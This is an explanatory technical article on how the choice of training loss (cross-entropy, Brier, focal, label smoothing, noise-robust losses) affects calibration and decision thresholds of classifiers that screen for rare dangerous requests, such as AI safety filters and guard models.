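# How the choice of training loss shapes a model's behaviour on rare but catastrophic inputs

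## What is a training loss, and why do rare dangers test it?

A training loss is a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the correct answers, averaged over a set of examples. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until that average is as small as the procedure can make it. For instance, a model that sorts chatbot requests into safe and dangerous learns from requests that people have already labelled, and the loss determines how much each kind of mistake counts.

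Several losses are in common use, and cross-entropy is the default for classifiers and for language models, which learn by predicting the next word or word fragment (Komisarenko, 2026, *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning*). Zhou, You and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Losses Created Equal*, compared cross-entropy with three other losses and found largely identical accuracy on test data when the network was large enough and trained for long enough. But they compared accuracy, and their classes had equal numbers of examples. In contrast, a service that screens for people seeking help with a biological weapon receives almost entirely harmless requests, and the few exceptions matter enormously.

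Suppose such a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. The base rate, the share of inputs that are dangerous, is 0.0001. Suppose also that letting a dangerous request through is 999 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. These invented figures are enough to show where the losses differ.

### From a score to a probability

A binary classifier reads an input and computes one raw score, the logit, written z, which can be any positive or negative number. The sigmoid function turns the logit into a probability:

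p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the reported probability, which is the probability of danger that the model outputs. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, z = log(p / (1 − p)). A logit of 0 gives p = 0.5, a logit of −4.6 gives 0.01, and a logit of −9.2 gives 0.0001. Small probabilities that are close together near zero can therefore be far apart as logits.

The true risk, written η (eta), is the probability that an input with these features is dangerous. It can be between 0 and 1, because two people may type the same question about a pathogen, one for coursework and one to cause harm, and we can't tell which is which from the text alone. The training data contains only a label y for each example, 1 for dangerous and 0 for safe, and not η itself.

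The usual training procedure is gradient descent. For each batch of examples, the program computes the loss, works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. The loss affects the model only through its slope. For cross-entropy, the slope with respect to the logit is p − y, the two-class case of a formula in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). A dangerous request scored at 0.01 has a slope of −0.99, so the next step raises its logit sharply, while a safe request with the same score has a slope of 0.01 and its logit hardly moves. Two losses can have the same best answer but quite different slopes at other answers.

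### Four losses in one notation

The probability that the model gives to the true class, written p_t, is p for a dangerous input and 1 − p for a safe one. Cross-entropy is −log p_t, and focal loss multiplies this by (1 − p_t)^γ. The two right-hand columns give the loss for an input scored at p = 0.01, with γ = 2 and α = 0.1.

| Loss | Dangerous input (y = 1) | Safe input (y = 0) | Dangerous, p = 0.01 | Safe, p = 0.01 |
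|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p | −log(1 − p) | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| Brier, (p − y)² | (1 − p)² | p² | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| Focal | −(1 − p)^γ log p | −p^γ log(1 − p) | 4.51 | 0.000001 |
| Label smoothing | −(1 − α/2) log p − (α/2) log(1 − p) | −(α/2) log p − (1 − α/2) log(1 − p) | 4.38 | 0.24 |

Cross-entropy came into deep learning from statistics, where it is the negative log-likelihood of small models such as logistic regression. It goes to infinity as p_t approaches zero.

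The Brier loss began in weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score for rain forecasts that forecasters could not improve by "hedging", or announcing a probability other than their honest estimate. The original version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it equals twice (p − y)².

Focal loss is the one designed with a rare class in mind. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for a detector that examines between 10,000 and 100,000 candidate locations in each image, only a few of which contain an object. Under cross-entropy, each patch of obvious background has a small loss, but there are so many patches that their total loss outweighs that of the objects. The extra factor in focal loss reduces the loss on these easy examples. With γ = 2, the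 value that worked best in the paper's experiments, the loss on an example with p_t = 0.9 is 100 times smaller than under cross-entropy, while the loss on a misclassified example is at most four times smaller.

Label smoothing keeps the cross-entropy formula but changes the targets. With a smoothing parameter α, a dangerous example has the target 1 − α/2 instead of 1, and a safe one has α/2 instead of 0. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* introduced the method to make a model less confident, and with 1,000 classes and α = 0.1 the error rate fell by about 0.2 percentage points. As a side effect, shown in the table, a safe request correctly scored at 0.01 has more than twenty times the loss it would have under cross-entropy. Some of that loss would remain at any score, and the rest arises because 0.01 is below the target of 0.05.

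### What a reported probability ought to mean

A model is calibrated when its reported probabilities match observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example, in which about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. Likewise, if a calibrated model gives each of 10,000 requests a 0.01 probability of being dangerous, about 100 of them should be dangerous.

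Those two illustrations count different things, a distinction Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023) make in their survey, *Calibration of Neural Networks*. One method counts how often the predicted class is correct, whichever class that is, and the other counts how often the positive class (here, danger) occurs at a given score. Under the first method, a request scored at 0.01 counts as a prediction of "safe" with confidence 0.99, along with many trivial cases. Tail calibration requires only that the probabilities be right on the rare events or extreme scores that matter, regardless of how accurate they are on the average input.

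The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number n_m of predictions in it:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

If 900 predictions have average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.93, and another 100 have average confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.60, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.028. Each bin is weighted by its share of the predictions, so a bin with few predictions barely affects the ECE, which makes the measure awkward for rare events.

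A confident error is a wrong prediction to which the model gives high probability. The error that matters here is giving a dangerous request a very low probability of being dangerous, such as 0.0001. Good calibration limits how often such errors occur but does not rule them out. Of 10,000 requests that a calibrated model scores at 0.0001, one will on average be dangerous.

A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to work of 1968 and the idea to at least 1952. In Brier's data, for example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who announced the actual frequency, 0.3, every time would have scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, the lowest score possible for a constant forecast. Always announcing 0.2 would have scored 0.44, and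 always announcing 0 would have scored 0.60. Cross-entropy is also proper. Focal loss and label smoothing generally are not, so a model that minimised either perfectly would report something other than the true probability. Properness describes only the minimum, however, and Komisarenko cautions that finite data and imperfect optimisation usually keep training from reaching it.

### A threshold of one in a thousand

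A probability becomes a decision by way of a threshold t, the reported probability above which the service flags an input, blocks it or sends it for review. The best threshold follows from the costs. Let a false alarm cost 1, a miss 999 and a correct decision nothing. Flagging a request with true risk η costs 1 if the request is safe, hence 1 − η on average. Letting it through costs 999η on average. Flagging is the cheaper course when

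1 − η < 999η, that is, when η > 1 / (1 + 999) = 0.001.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives the general rule, in which the threshold t is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. It is therefore often right to act on a possibility that is unlikely to be true. In Elkan's example, a bank sensibly refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. Standard learning algorithms implicitly use a threshold of 0.5, which is right only if both mistakes cost the same.

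Now take two requests, one with a true risk of 0.0001 and one with 0.01. Letting the first through costs 0.10 on average and flagging it costs 1.00, so the service should let it through. Letting the second through costs 9.99 on average and flagging it costs 0.99, so the service should flag it. Both requests are at least 99% likely to be harmless, and a person glancing at the scores might well call both safe. The service can make the right decision on each only if p accurately estimates η when the risk is very low. In logits, the two requests are at −9.2 and −4.6, with the threshold halfway between them at −6.9.

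This is also where a popular repair needs care. Temperature scaling divides all of a trained model's logits by one number T, chosen to minimise cross-entropy on labelled examples held back from training. Guo and colleagues proposed it for neural networks that were too sure of themselves; a T above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits always leaves the predicted class unchanged. But the predicted class is the more probable one, so for two classes that guarantee concerns a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.001 it offers nothing. With T = 2 the logit −9.2 becomes −4.6, the reported probability rises from 0.0001 to about 0.01, and a request that would have passed now sets off the alarm. (The ranking of requests does stay the same.)

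Fitting T can fail as a repair when danger is rare. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-back examples, the cross-entropy keeps falling as T shrinks towards zero, so fitting T makes the model more confident without limit. They regard this as a real concern when the held-back set is too small. At a base rate of 0.0001, a random sample of 5,000 requests has about a 61% chance of containing no dangerous request, in which case a classifier that scores all 5,000 below 0.5 makes no mistakes.

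### How averages hide the problem

A model that calls every request safe is right 999,900 times in a million. Its accuracy is 99.99%, and it stops nothing.

*Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) discusses a set of tornado forecasts that John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published in 1884. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 2,708 were correct, a success rate of over 96%. Critics soon observed that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have achieved 98.2%. Finley's forecasts were still better, despite their lower accuracy. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that a forecaster or classifier flags, and Finley flagged 28 of 51 tornadoes, or 55%, while the constant forecast has a recall of zero. His false positive rate, the share of safe cases flagged, was only 72 of 2,752, or 2.6%. Elkan describes similar behaviour in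 C4.5, a standard algorithm for building decision trees. When all classes but one are rare, C4.5 often prunes its tree down to a single rule that puts everything in the common class.

Predicting probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers does not by itself solve this problem. Suppose all 100 dangerous requests fall within a recognisable group of 10,000, so the true risk is 0.01 inside the group and zero outside it. One model reports 0.0001 for every request, while another reports 0.01 inside the group and zero elsewhere. Both are perfectly calibrated, and at a threshold of 0.5 both are 99.99% accurate. At the threshold of 0.001, the first model flags nothing and incurs a penalty of 99,900 for its misses, while the second flags the whole group and incurs a penalty of 9,900 for its false alarms. Brier warned in 1950 that agreement between forecast and observed frequencies cannot show how useful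 forecasts are, because one must also know how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1.

This difference affects cross-entropy far more than the Brier loss. Between the first model and the second, the average Brier loss falls from 0.00009999 to 0.000099, or about 1%, while average cross-entropy falls from 0.00102 to 0.00056, or 45%. Learning the one distinction that produces the tenfold saving therefore barely reduces the Brier loss in relative terms. Relative reductions don't fully determine what a model learns, because gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, but they show how much the choice of loss can obscure a difference between models.

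### Where the loss enters a safety system

The arithmetic above applies most directly to a guard model, a separate model that classifies requests or responses as safe or unsafe. It applies without changes because a guard model has a logit, a reported probability and a threshold that its operator can set.

A monitor may instead be an activation probe, a small classifier that developers train on another model's internal states. It too produces a logit, and the operator again picks the threshold. Its input is those internal states rather than the text, so its loss can only shape how it uses features that the other model learned in earlier training, usually with a different loss.

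A chatbot that refuses requests itself has no separate danger score to compare with 0.001. It assigns probabilities to the next word or word fragment, and it refuses when it produces the words that begin a refusal. Cross-entropy shapes those probabilities first, and developers then adjust them with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards instead of labelled answers. Mattei and Loureiro describe language models as somewhat well calibrated after the first stage and warn that the second puts this at risk. How harmful a missed danger would be affects training, if at all, through the choice of training examples and rewards. Because a chatbot usually draws its words at random according to their probabilities, a 0.001 chance of complying with a dangerous request means that someone who sends it a thousand times should expect to succeed about once.

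## What probability does each loss teach a model to report?

The score that a trained model gives a request depends on where its loss is lowest and on how close training gets to that point. To see the loss's part alone, suppose that the training data are unlimited and that the model is flexible enough to give every group of indistinguishable requests its own score. A fraction η of the group is dangerous, so the average loss on the group is

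E(p) = η ℓ₁(p) + (1 − η) ℓ₀(p),

where ℓ₁ is the loss on a dangerous request and ℓ₀ the loss on a safe one. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, call this the pointwise risk. A perfectly trained model reports the p that makes it smallest.

### Cross-entropy and the Brier loss give the true risk

Differentiating E(p) for cross-entropy gives

−η/p + (1 − η)/(1 − p) = (p − η) / (p(1 − p)),

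and for the Brier loss

−2η(1 − p) + 2(1 − η)p = 2(p − η).

Both slopes are negative when p is below η and positive when p is above it, so the minimum is at p = η. Reid and Williamson show that the slope of every differentiable proper loss is (p − η) multiplied by a factor that depends only on p. The factor affects how steeply the loss rises on either side of the minimum, but not where the minimum is.

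With either loss, the service can therefore use its threshold of 0.001 without adjustment. This assumes that all examples have equal weight, because giving dangerous examples more weight changes the probability that minimizes the loss, even for cross-entropy.

### Focal loss inflates small risks

Suppose a model receives 1,000 indistinguishable requests, one of them dangerous. If it reports the true risk, 0.001, for each request, its total cross-entropy is about 7.9. Raising the score to 0.073 increases the total to about 78. Under focal loss with γ = 2, the same change reduces the total from about 6.9 to 2.7. Focal loss multiplies the loss on each safe request by p², where p is the reported risk, so overstating the risk of the 999 safe requests adds little to the total, while the loss on the dangerous request falls by two thirds.

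The exact minimum comes from the derivatives of the two halves of the loss. Define

φ(v) = (1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) v ln v.

The slope of the focal loss is then −φ(p)/p on a dangerous request and φ(1 − p)/(1 − p) on a safe one. Setting the average slope to zero gives

η φ(p)/p = (1 − η) φ(1 − p)/(1 − p),

and rearranging gives

η/(1 − η) = [p/φ(p)] / [(1 − p)/φ(1 − p)].

Komisarenko and Kull (2024) prove in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* that focal loss is convex in p, so this point is the minimum. When γ = 0, focal loss becomes cross-entropy, φ equals 1 everywhere, and the formula correctly reduces to p = η.

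For rare dangers the formula has a simpler form. As p approaches zero, φ(p) approaches 1. In φ(1 − p), the first term is p^γ, and the second is close to γp^γ because −ln(1 − p) is close to p. Together they make (1 + γ)p^γ, so

η ≈ (1 + γ) p^(γ+1).

With γ = 2, the true risk is roughly three times the cube of the reported probability. This approximation overstates the true risk by about 15% or less at the scores considered here, so it's good for intuition, but setting a threshold requires the full formula. The distortion grows quickly with γ. A true risk of 0.001 is reported as about 0.023 when γ = 1, 0.073 when γ = 2 and 0.22 when γ = 5.

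Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, established what can and can't be trusted in such a score. They prove that a model which minimises focal loss still picks the most probable class, for any γ. They also prove that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero. With two classes the error in the reported probability always has the same direction: unless the true probabilities are 0, 0.5 or 1, the model gives the likelier class too little probability. For a rare danger the likelier class is "safe", so the model overstates the danger. (With more classes the error can go the other way. They found overconfident cases with as few as five classes, at very small γ.)

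The guarantee about picking the right class, like the one for temperature scaling, applies at a threshold of 0.5, so it doesn't cover a safety filter that uses a threshold of 0.001.

Their third result is that the equation above can correct the model's probabilities by recovering η from p in closed form, without fitting anything to new data. They tested it on an artificial three-class problem with known true probabilities. Small networks trained with focal loss correctly identified the most likely class but gave it too low a probability. Temperature scaling reduced this error but left much of it, while the formula removed almost all of it.

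### Focal loss as a proper loss behind a fixed map

Komisarenko and Kull derive the same formula differently, by showing that focal loss equals a proper loss applied to a transformed score. Suppose the network had an extra final layer, with no adjustable parameters, that turned p into the corrected probability. Training this extended network with a certain proper loss would give exactly the same gradients as training the original network with focal loss. The proper loss has no closed form, but one can tabulate it numerically.

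So the probability is the extended network's output, and the usual practice of reading p itself omits the last layer. In their example, 80 of 100 training examples with identical features are positive. A model trained with a proper loss learns to report 0.8, while one trained with focal loss at γ = 2 learns to report just over 0.62. This underconfidence can offset the overconfidence that networks tend to show on new data, which is why focal loss can still look well calibrated in practice.

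The missing layer turns out to be close to temperature scaling with T below 1, which pushes probabilities away from 0.5. For two classes, Komisarenko and Kull prove that the map lies between two temperature scalings, one with 1/T = γ + 1 and the other with

1/T = γ + 1 − ln(γ + 1)/2.

For γ = 2, correcting a score therefore requires multiplying its logit by between 2.45 and 3. They also fitted the best single temperature numerically and found 1/T ≈ 0.95γ + 0.85, or 2.75 for γ = 2, with an error below 0.001 on the probability scale.

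An error of 0.001 is as large as the threshold here, though it would be negligible in most applications. At the scores that matter, the fit is more accurate than its worst case. It converts a report of 0.0727 to 0.0009, while the exact formula gives 0.001. The proven bounds are much looser, allowing any true risk between about 0.0005 and 0.002 for the same report. An operator has no reason to rely on the fit or the bounds, since the exact formula is easy to compute. With three classes, a single temperature approximates the formula even less well, and the error of the best fit reaches 8 percentage points at γ = 9.

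Other losses can be repaired in the way focal loss can. Komisarenko extends the decomposition to other losses that depend only on the probability given to the true class. *Calm Composite Losses* (Bao and Charoenphakdee, 2025) identifies several more improper losses whose outputs a suitable function converts into true probabilities. Charoenphakdee and colleagues give the hinge loss, used in support vector machines, as an example of a loss for which no such function exists.

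### Label smoothing puts a floor under every score

Label smoothing needs less algebra. With its targets of 1 − α/2 for a dangerous request and α/2 for a safe one, the average target in a group with true risk η is

η(1 − α/2) + (1 − η)α/2 = (1 − α)η + α/2.

The loss is still cross-entropy, whose minimum is at the average target. Hence

p = (1 − α)η + α/2.

According to *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024), a model that minimises the label-smoothing loss reports a mixture of the true probabilities and a uniform distribution, whatever the number of classes. With two classes and α = 0.1, such a model never reports a score below 0.05, even for a request that is certainly harmless.

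*Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) points out that flipping labels at random produces the same average targets as label smoothing, which gives another way to picture the floor. For α = 0.1 and two classes, the matching flip rate is 5%. Applied to the service's 1,000,000 requests, that would mark about 49,995 safe requests as dangerous and leave about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones correctly marked. A model trained on those labels would learn what counts as dangerous almost entirely from mislabelled safe requests. Label smoothing uses the average of the flips, so it shifts the reported probabilities by the same amount without adding noise.

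### What happens at a threshold of one in a thousand

The table gives the reported probability at each loss's minimum, with the logit in brackets.

| True risk η | Cross-entropy or Brier | Focal, γ = 2 | Label smoothing, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 (−9.210) | 0.0335 (−3.362) | 0.0501 (−2.943) |
| 0.001 | 0.001 (−6.907) | 0.0727 (−2.545) | 0.0509 (−2.926) |
| 0.01 | 0.01 (−4.595) | 0.154 (−1.706) | 0.0590 (−2.769) |

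If the operator switches from cross-entropy to label smoothing and keeps the threshold at 0.001, the filter flags every request, because the lowest possible score is fifty times the threshold. With focal loss and the same threshold, the filter flags every request unless its true risk is below about three in a billion. Flagging all 1,000,000 requests incurs a penalty of 999,900 for false alarms, about ten times the penalty for flagging none, so the operator would do better to switch the filter off.

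A test at the usual threshold of 0.5 would not reveal the problem, because all four minimisers fall on the same side of 0.5 as the true risk.

In this idealised setting, both distortions preserve the order of the requests, so the operator can fix them by correcting every score or by moving the threshold to the score that corresponds to a true risk of 0.001. That score is 0.0727 for focal loss and 0.0509 for label smoothing. With its new threshold, each model makes the same decisions as a model trained with cross-entropy.

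### Undoing the distortion when data are finite

Real models don't reach the minimum exactly, and the correction magnifies their error. The magnification is greater when the loss gives different risks similar logits. At the minimum, the logits for true risks of 0.0001 and 0.001 differ by 2.30 under cross-entropy, about 0.82 under focal loss, and only 0.017 under label smoothing.

Near the threshold, correcting a focal score multiplies any small error in its logit by about 2.8. For label smoothing the multiplier is about 54, and at a true risk of 0.0001 it is over 500. Suppose that a request has a true risk of exactly 0.001 and that the model's logit is off by 0.1 in either direction:

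| Loss | Estimated risk, logit 0.1 too low | Estimated risk, logit 0.1 too high |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.0009 | 0.0011 |
| Focal, corrected | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Label smoothing, corrected | −0.0041 | 0.0066 |

The focal estimates remain usable, but the smoothed ones range from an impossible negative probability to more than six times the true risk. The comparison assumes that training leaves errors of similar size under each loss. This may not hold exactly, but only a very large difference in those errors would offset the gap between a factor of 54 and one of 2.8.

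If a model trained with label smoothing fitted the average target of every group exactly, subtracting α/2 from its outputs and dividing by 1 − α would recover the observed frequencies. Yamasaki and Tanaka (2023) prove in *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification* that this correction gives the true probabilities at the minimum of the loss. But when they trained an 18-layer image classifier with α = 0.2 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the corrected outputs for 81% of the test images were not a valid probability distribution, because at least one was below 0 or above 1. An operator could replace the negative values with zero, but every input with a negative value would then get the same score, which would erase any difference in risk between them.

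Label smoothing can also disturb the order of the scores in practice, even though the formula preserves it. Xia and colleagues studied selective classification, in which a system accepts a model's most confident predictions and sends the rest elsewhere, for example to a person. Only the ranking of the predictions matters for this task, and they argue that label smoothing preserves it only where the model fits the data well. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, they measured the share of predictions each model could accept while keeping errors among them to 1%. That share was close to zero for all their label-smoothed models.

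The damage was greater on unfamiliar inputs. When they mixed in sketches of the same classes and accepted the most confident 10% of all predictions, 6.4% of the accepted sketches were wrong under cross-entropy and 17.8% under label smoothing with α = 0.1. These experiments rank predictions by confidence in a 1,000-way choice rather than by a two-class danger score, so the figures don't carry over directly. The weakness is still worrying for a filter, because a new kind of dangerous request is also an input that the model fits badly.

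The focal correction can also fail. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that it improved the calibration of a 110-layer network on a large set of house-number photographs but worsened it on CIFAR-10. It helped less when they reduced the training data to a tenth or used deeper networks. Their explanation is that a large network with too little data fits the individual labels, which are all 0 or 1, so its scores become more extreme than those at the focal minimum. The correction then makes these overconfident scores even more extreme. With γ = 2, it converts a score of 0.01 into a risk of about three in a million, which is right if the network has reached the minimum but dangerously low if it has memorised its training examples. The formula is exact, but an operator needs labelled data from outside the training set to check whether it applies.

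Yamasaki and Tanaka avoid the need for this correction in label smoothing by smoothing the model's output in the same way as the target before comparing the two. The loss is then lowest when the smoothed output equals the smoothed true risk, which happens only at p = η, so the loss is proper again and the floor disappears. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.2, this version misclassified 7.0% of test images, against 7.8% for ordinary label smoothing. As α approaches 1, the modified loss becomes the Brier loss, up to a constant factor. When the model has the correct form, the modified loss needs more data than cross-entropy to estimate the same probabilities, but it was less affected by mislabelled outliers in Yamasaki and Tanaka's simulations.

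## How does each loss correct a danger the model confidently calls safe?

Suppose that partway through training, a model gives an unmistakably dangerous request a score of 0.001, which is a logit of about −6.9. All four losses have their minimum at a much higher score, but they raise the logit at very different speeds.

We define the push as the size of the loss's slope with respect to the logit z. If training could adjust z directly, a push of 1 with a step size of 0.1 would change it by 0.1.

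### The slope of each loss

By the chain rule, the loss's slope with respect to the logit z is its slope with respect to p multiplied by p(1 − p), the slope of the sigmoid. If the result is negative, training raises the logit.

| Loss | Slope on a dangerous input | Slope on a safe input |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −(1 − p) | p |
| Brier | −2p(1 − p)² | 2p²(1 − p) |
| Focal | −(1 − p) φ(p) | p φ(1 − p) |
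| Label smoothing | −(1 − α/2 − p) | p − α/2 |

Here φ is the function from the formula for the focal minimum. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) prove in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* that the focal gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by φ. With γ = 2, φ is above 1 when the model gives the true class a probability below about 0.3, and below 1 otherwise.

For the dangerous request at p = 0.001, the upward push is 0.999 under cross-entropy, 0.949 under label smoothing with α = 0.1, and 1.01 under focal loss with γ = 2, but only 0.002 under the Brier loss.

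The Brier push is so small because the sigmoid is almost flat at extreme logits. Near p = 0, moving the logit barely changes p, and so barely changes the squared error. Cross-entropy avoids this because its slope with respect to p is −1/p, which grows in size as fast as the sigmoid flattens, so the two effects cancel. The Brier slope with respect to p never exceeds 2 in size, so it cannot offset the flattening. The Brier push on a danger peaks at about 0.30, when p = 1/3, and shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence that the danger is safe increases.

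If the logit moved freely, raising p from 0.001 to 0.5 with a step size of 0.1 would take about 79 steps under cross-entropy and about 5,100 under the Brier loss. Starting from p = 0.0001, it would take about 102 steps under cross-entropy and about 50,000 under the Brier loss. A larger step size is a poor remedy because it also enlarges the updates from every other example.

Cross-entropy also limits the correction. The loss is unbounded, but its gradient with respect to the logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so a danger to which the model assigns a probability of one in a million gets practically the same correction as one it puts at one in a thousand.

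### One danger against 10,000 safe requests

A real network can't change one example's logit in isolation, because its logits depend on shared parameters. The simplest of these is the bias, a constant added to every logit. Its gradient is the sum of the contributions from all examples. The table compares the contribution from the missed danger with the total from 10,000 safe requests that the model scores at 0.01.

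| Loss | One danger, p = 0.001 | One safe request, p = 0.01 | 10,000 safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | up 0.999 | down 0.01 | down 100 |
| Brier | up 0.002 | down 0.0002 | down 2.0 |
| Focal, γ = 2 | up 1.01 | down 0.000003 | down 0.03 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | up 0.949 | up 0.04 | up 400 |

Under cross-entropy, the safe requests outweigh the danger by 100 to 1. This is correct for the bias, because if scores of 0.01 on 10,000 requests were accurate, there would be about 100 dangers, and there is only one. Under the Brier loss, the safe requests outweigh the danger by almost 1,000 to 1.

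With focal loss, the push from the danger is instead 34 times the total push from the safe requests. The danger's push is only about 1% stronger than with cross-entropy, but the safe requests' total push is over 3,000 times weaker. Focal loss therefore gives rare cases influence almost entirely by reducing the influence of easy ones.

The drawback is the inflated score derived in the previous section. If training could change only the bias, it would raise every logit until the downward pressure on the bias from the safe requests balanced the upward pressure from the danger. They balance when the safe requests score about 0.033, close to the score focal loss produces for a true risk of one in 10,000.

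Label smoothing raises the scores of the safe requests because they are at 0.01, below its target of 0.05 for them. This also raises the danger's score but does not help separate it from the safe requests.

The number of safe requests matters less if the danger has a feature that none of them share, because only the danger's gradient then changes the weight on that feature. In that case, cross-entropy and focal loss work almost equally well, while the Brier loss is still slow. Focal loss should therefore help most with dangers that resemble ordinary requests.

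All of this applies only to misses in the training data. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained a 50-layer network with cross-entropy on the CIFAR-10 photographs, it became steadily more confident in its wrong answers on test images. They attribute this to cross-entropy still rewarding higher confidence on training examples the network already gets right, which enlarges the weights and makes all its predictions more extreme. Focal loss reduced the effect.

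### When the label is wrong

A strong push towards a label helps only if the label is correct. Suppose people label the service's 1,000,000 requests and get 0.1% of them wrong at random. About 1,000 safe requests would be labelled "dangerous", alongside the 100 real dangers. If the model scores all of these at 0.001, cross-entropy pushes their logits up with a total force of about 1,000 on the mislabelled requests and about 100 on the real dangers.

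With unlimited data, the errors have the same effect as label smoothing with α = 0.002. Any proper loss, including the Brier loss, is then minimised by a score of 0.001 + 0.998η. A completely harmless request scores 0.001, which equals the service's threshold, so any true risk above zero sets off the alarm. An operator who knew the error rate could raise the threshold to about 0.002.

With limited data, a large network can also memorise individual labels, and the choice of loss matters when this happens. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, randomly changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10. A network trained with cross-entropy gave the wrong labels low probability at first, but quickly raised that probability once it began to overfit.

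Their alternative, generalised cross-entropy, is

(1 − p_t^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1,

where p_t is again the probability given to the labelled class. As q approaches 0 this becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it becomes 1 − p_t, known as the mean absolute error. The loss is bounded, meaning that it can't exceed a fixed value, here 1/q. Its push is p_t^q (1 − p_t), which is the cross-entropy push multiplied by p_t^q. The more strongly the model disagrees with a label, the less that label counts. At q = 0.7, the value they used, a request labelled dangerous and scored at 0.001 has a push of 0.008 instead of 0.999. They also tested a truncated version, in which a label with a probability below 0.5 has no push at all.

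Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues compared these losses in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026), using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They randomly corrupted a share of the training labels and tested on clean ones. Their variant replaces the usual conversion from logits to probabilities with one matched to the loss, which makes the loss convex in the logits and easier to minimise. The figures are percentages, and the calibration error covers the probabilities of all classes.

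| Loss | CIFAR-10 accuracy, clean labels | CIFAR-10 accuracy, 40% noise | CIFAR-10 calibration error, 40% noise | CIFAR-100 accuracy, 40% noise | CIFAR-100 calibration error, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.8 | 77.3 | 25.3 | 42.3 | 6.1 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 90.6 | 83.8 | 13.0 | 51.4 | 37.2 |
| Minimax variant | 91.0 | 83.5 | 12.2 | 52.7 | 23.5 |

Both bounded losses barely reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 labels and raised it by six points or more under heavy noise. But they did not reliably improve calibration, since cross-entropy was by far the best calibrated on CIFAR-100. The classes were also of equal size, so the experiment gives little evidence about how these losses would handle a class that makes up one example in 10,000.

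### Why robustness costs the rare danger its influence

A missed danger and a mislabelled safe request both have a low score and the label "dangerous". A loss that depends only on the score and the label can't treat them differently, so if it ignores mislabelled safe requests, it also ignores missed dangers. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023), in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, describe the same problem for ordinary classes, where legitimate examples can look like outliers under a bounded loss and get too little gradient for the network to learn them. Zhang and Sabuncu's results show that the problem can be severe even with clean labels. On CIFAR-100, a network trained with mean absolute error peaked at 38.3% accuracy over 2,000 passes through the data, while one trained with cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven.

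Generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 has a worse effect on a safety filter than the Brier loss. It weakens the push of the missed danger to 0.008 but leaves the 10,000 safe requests with a total push of 99, about 12,500 times as large.

The minimum of the loss moves too. Setting the average slope to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = [η/(1 − η)]^(1/(1 − q)),

a two-class case of a relation in Bondugula and colleagues. With q = 0.7 the exponent is 3.33, so a true risk of 0.01 becomes a reported probability of about 0.0000002. At a threshold of 0.001, the filter would let through every request with a true risk below about 11%. Dividing the logits by 3.33 undoes this distortion if the model has reached the minimum. No correction exists for mean absolute error, which at its minimum reports zero for any true risk below one half.

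Researchers have since looked for losses that resist noise and still learn quickly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*, limit the ratio between a loss's steepest and shallowest slopes with respect to p. One of their losses is −log(p_t + a), where the constant a stops the slope from growing without limit as p_t approaches zero. Combined with a second robust loss, it reached 81.3% accuracy on a version of CIFAR-10 with error-prone human labels, against 77.8% for generalised cross-entropy and 62.0% for cross-entropy. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) derives broad families of robust losses from simple functions of one variable. These losses also depend only on scores and labels, so the same conflict over rare dangers applies to them.

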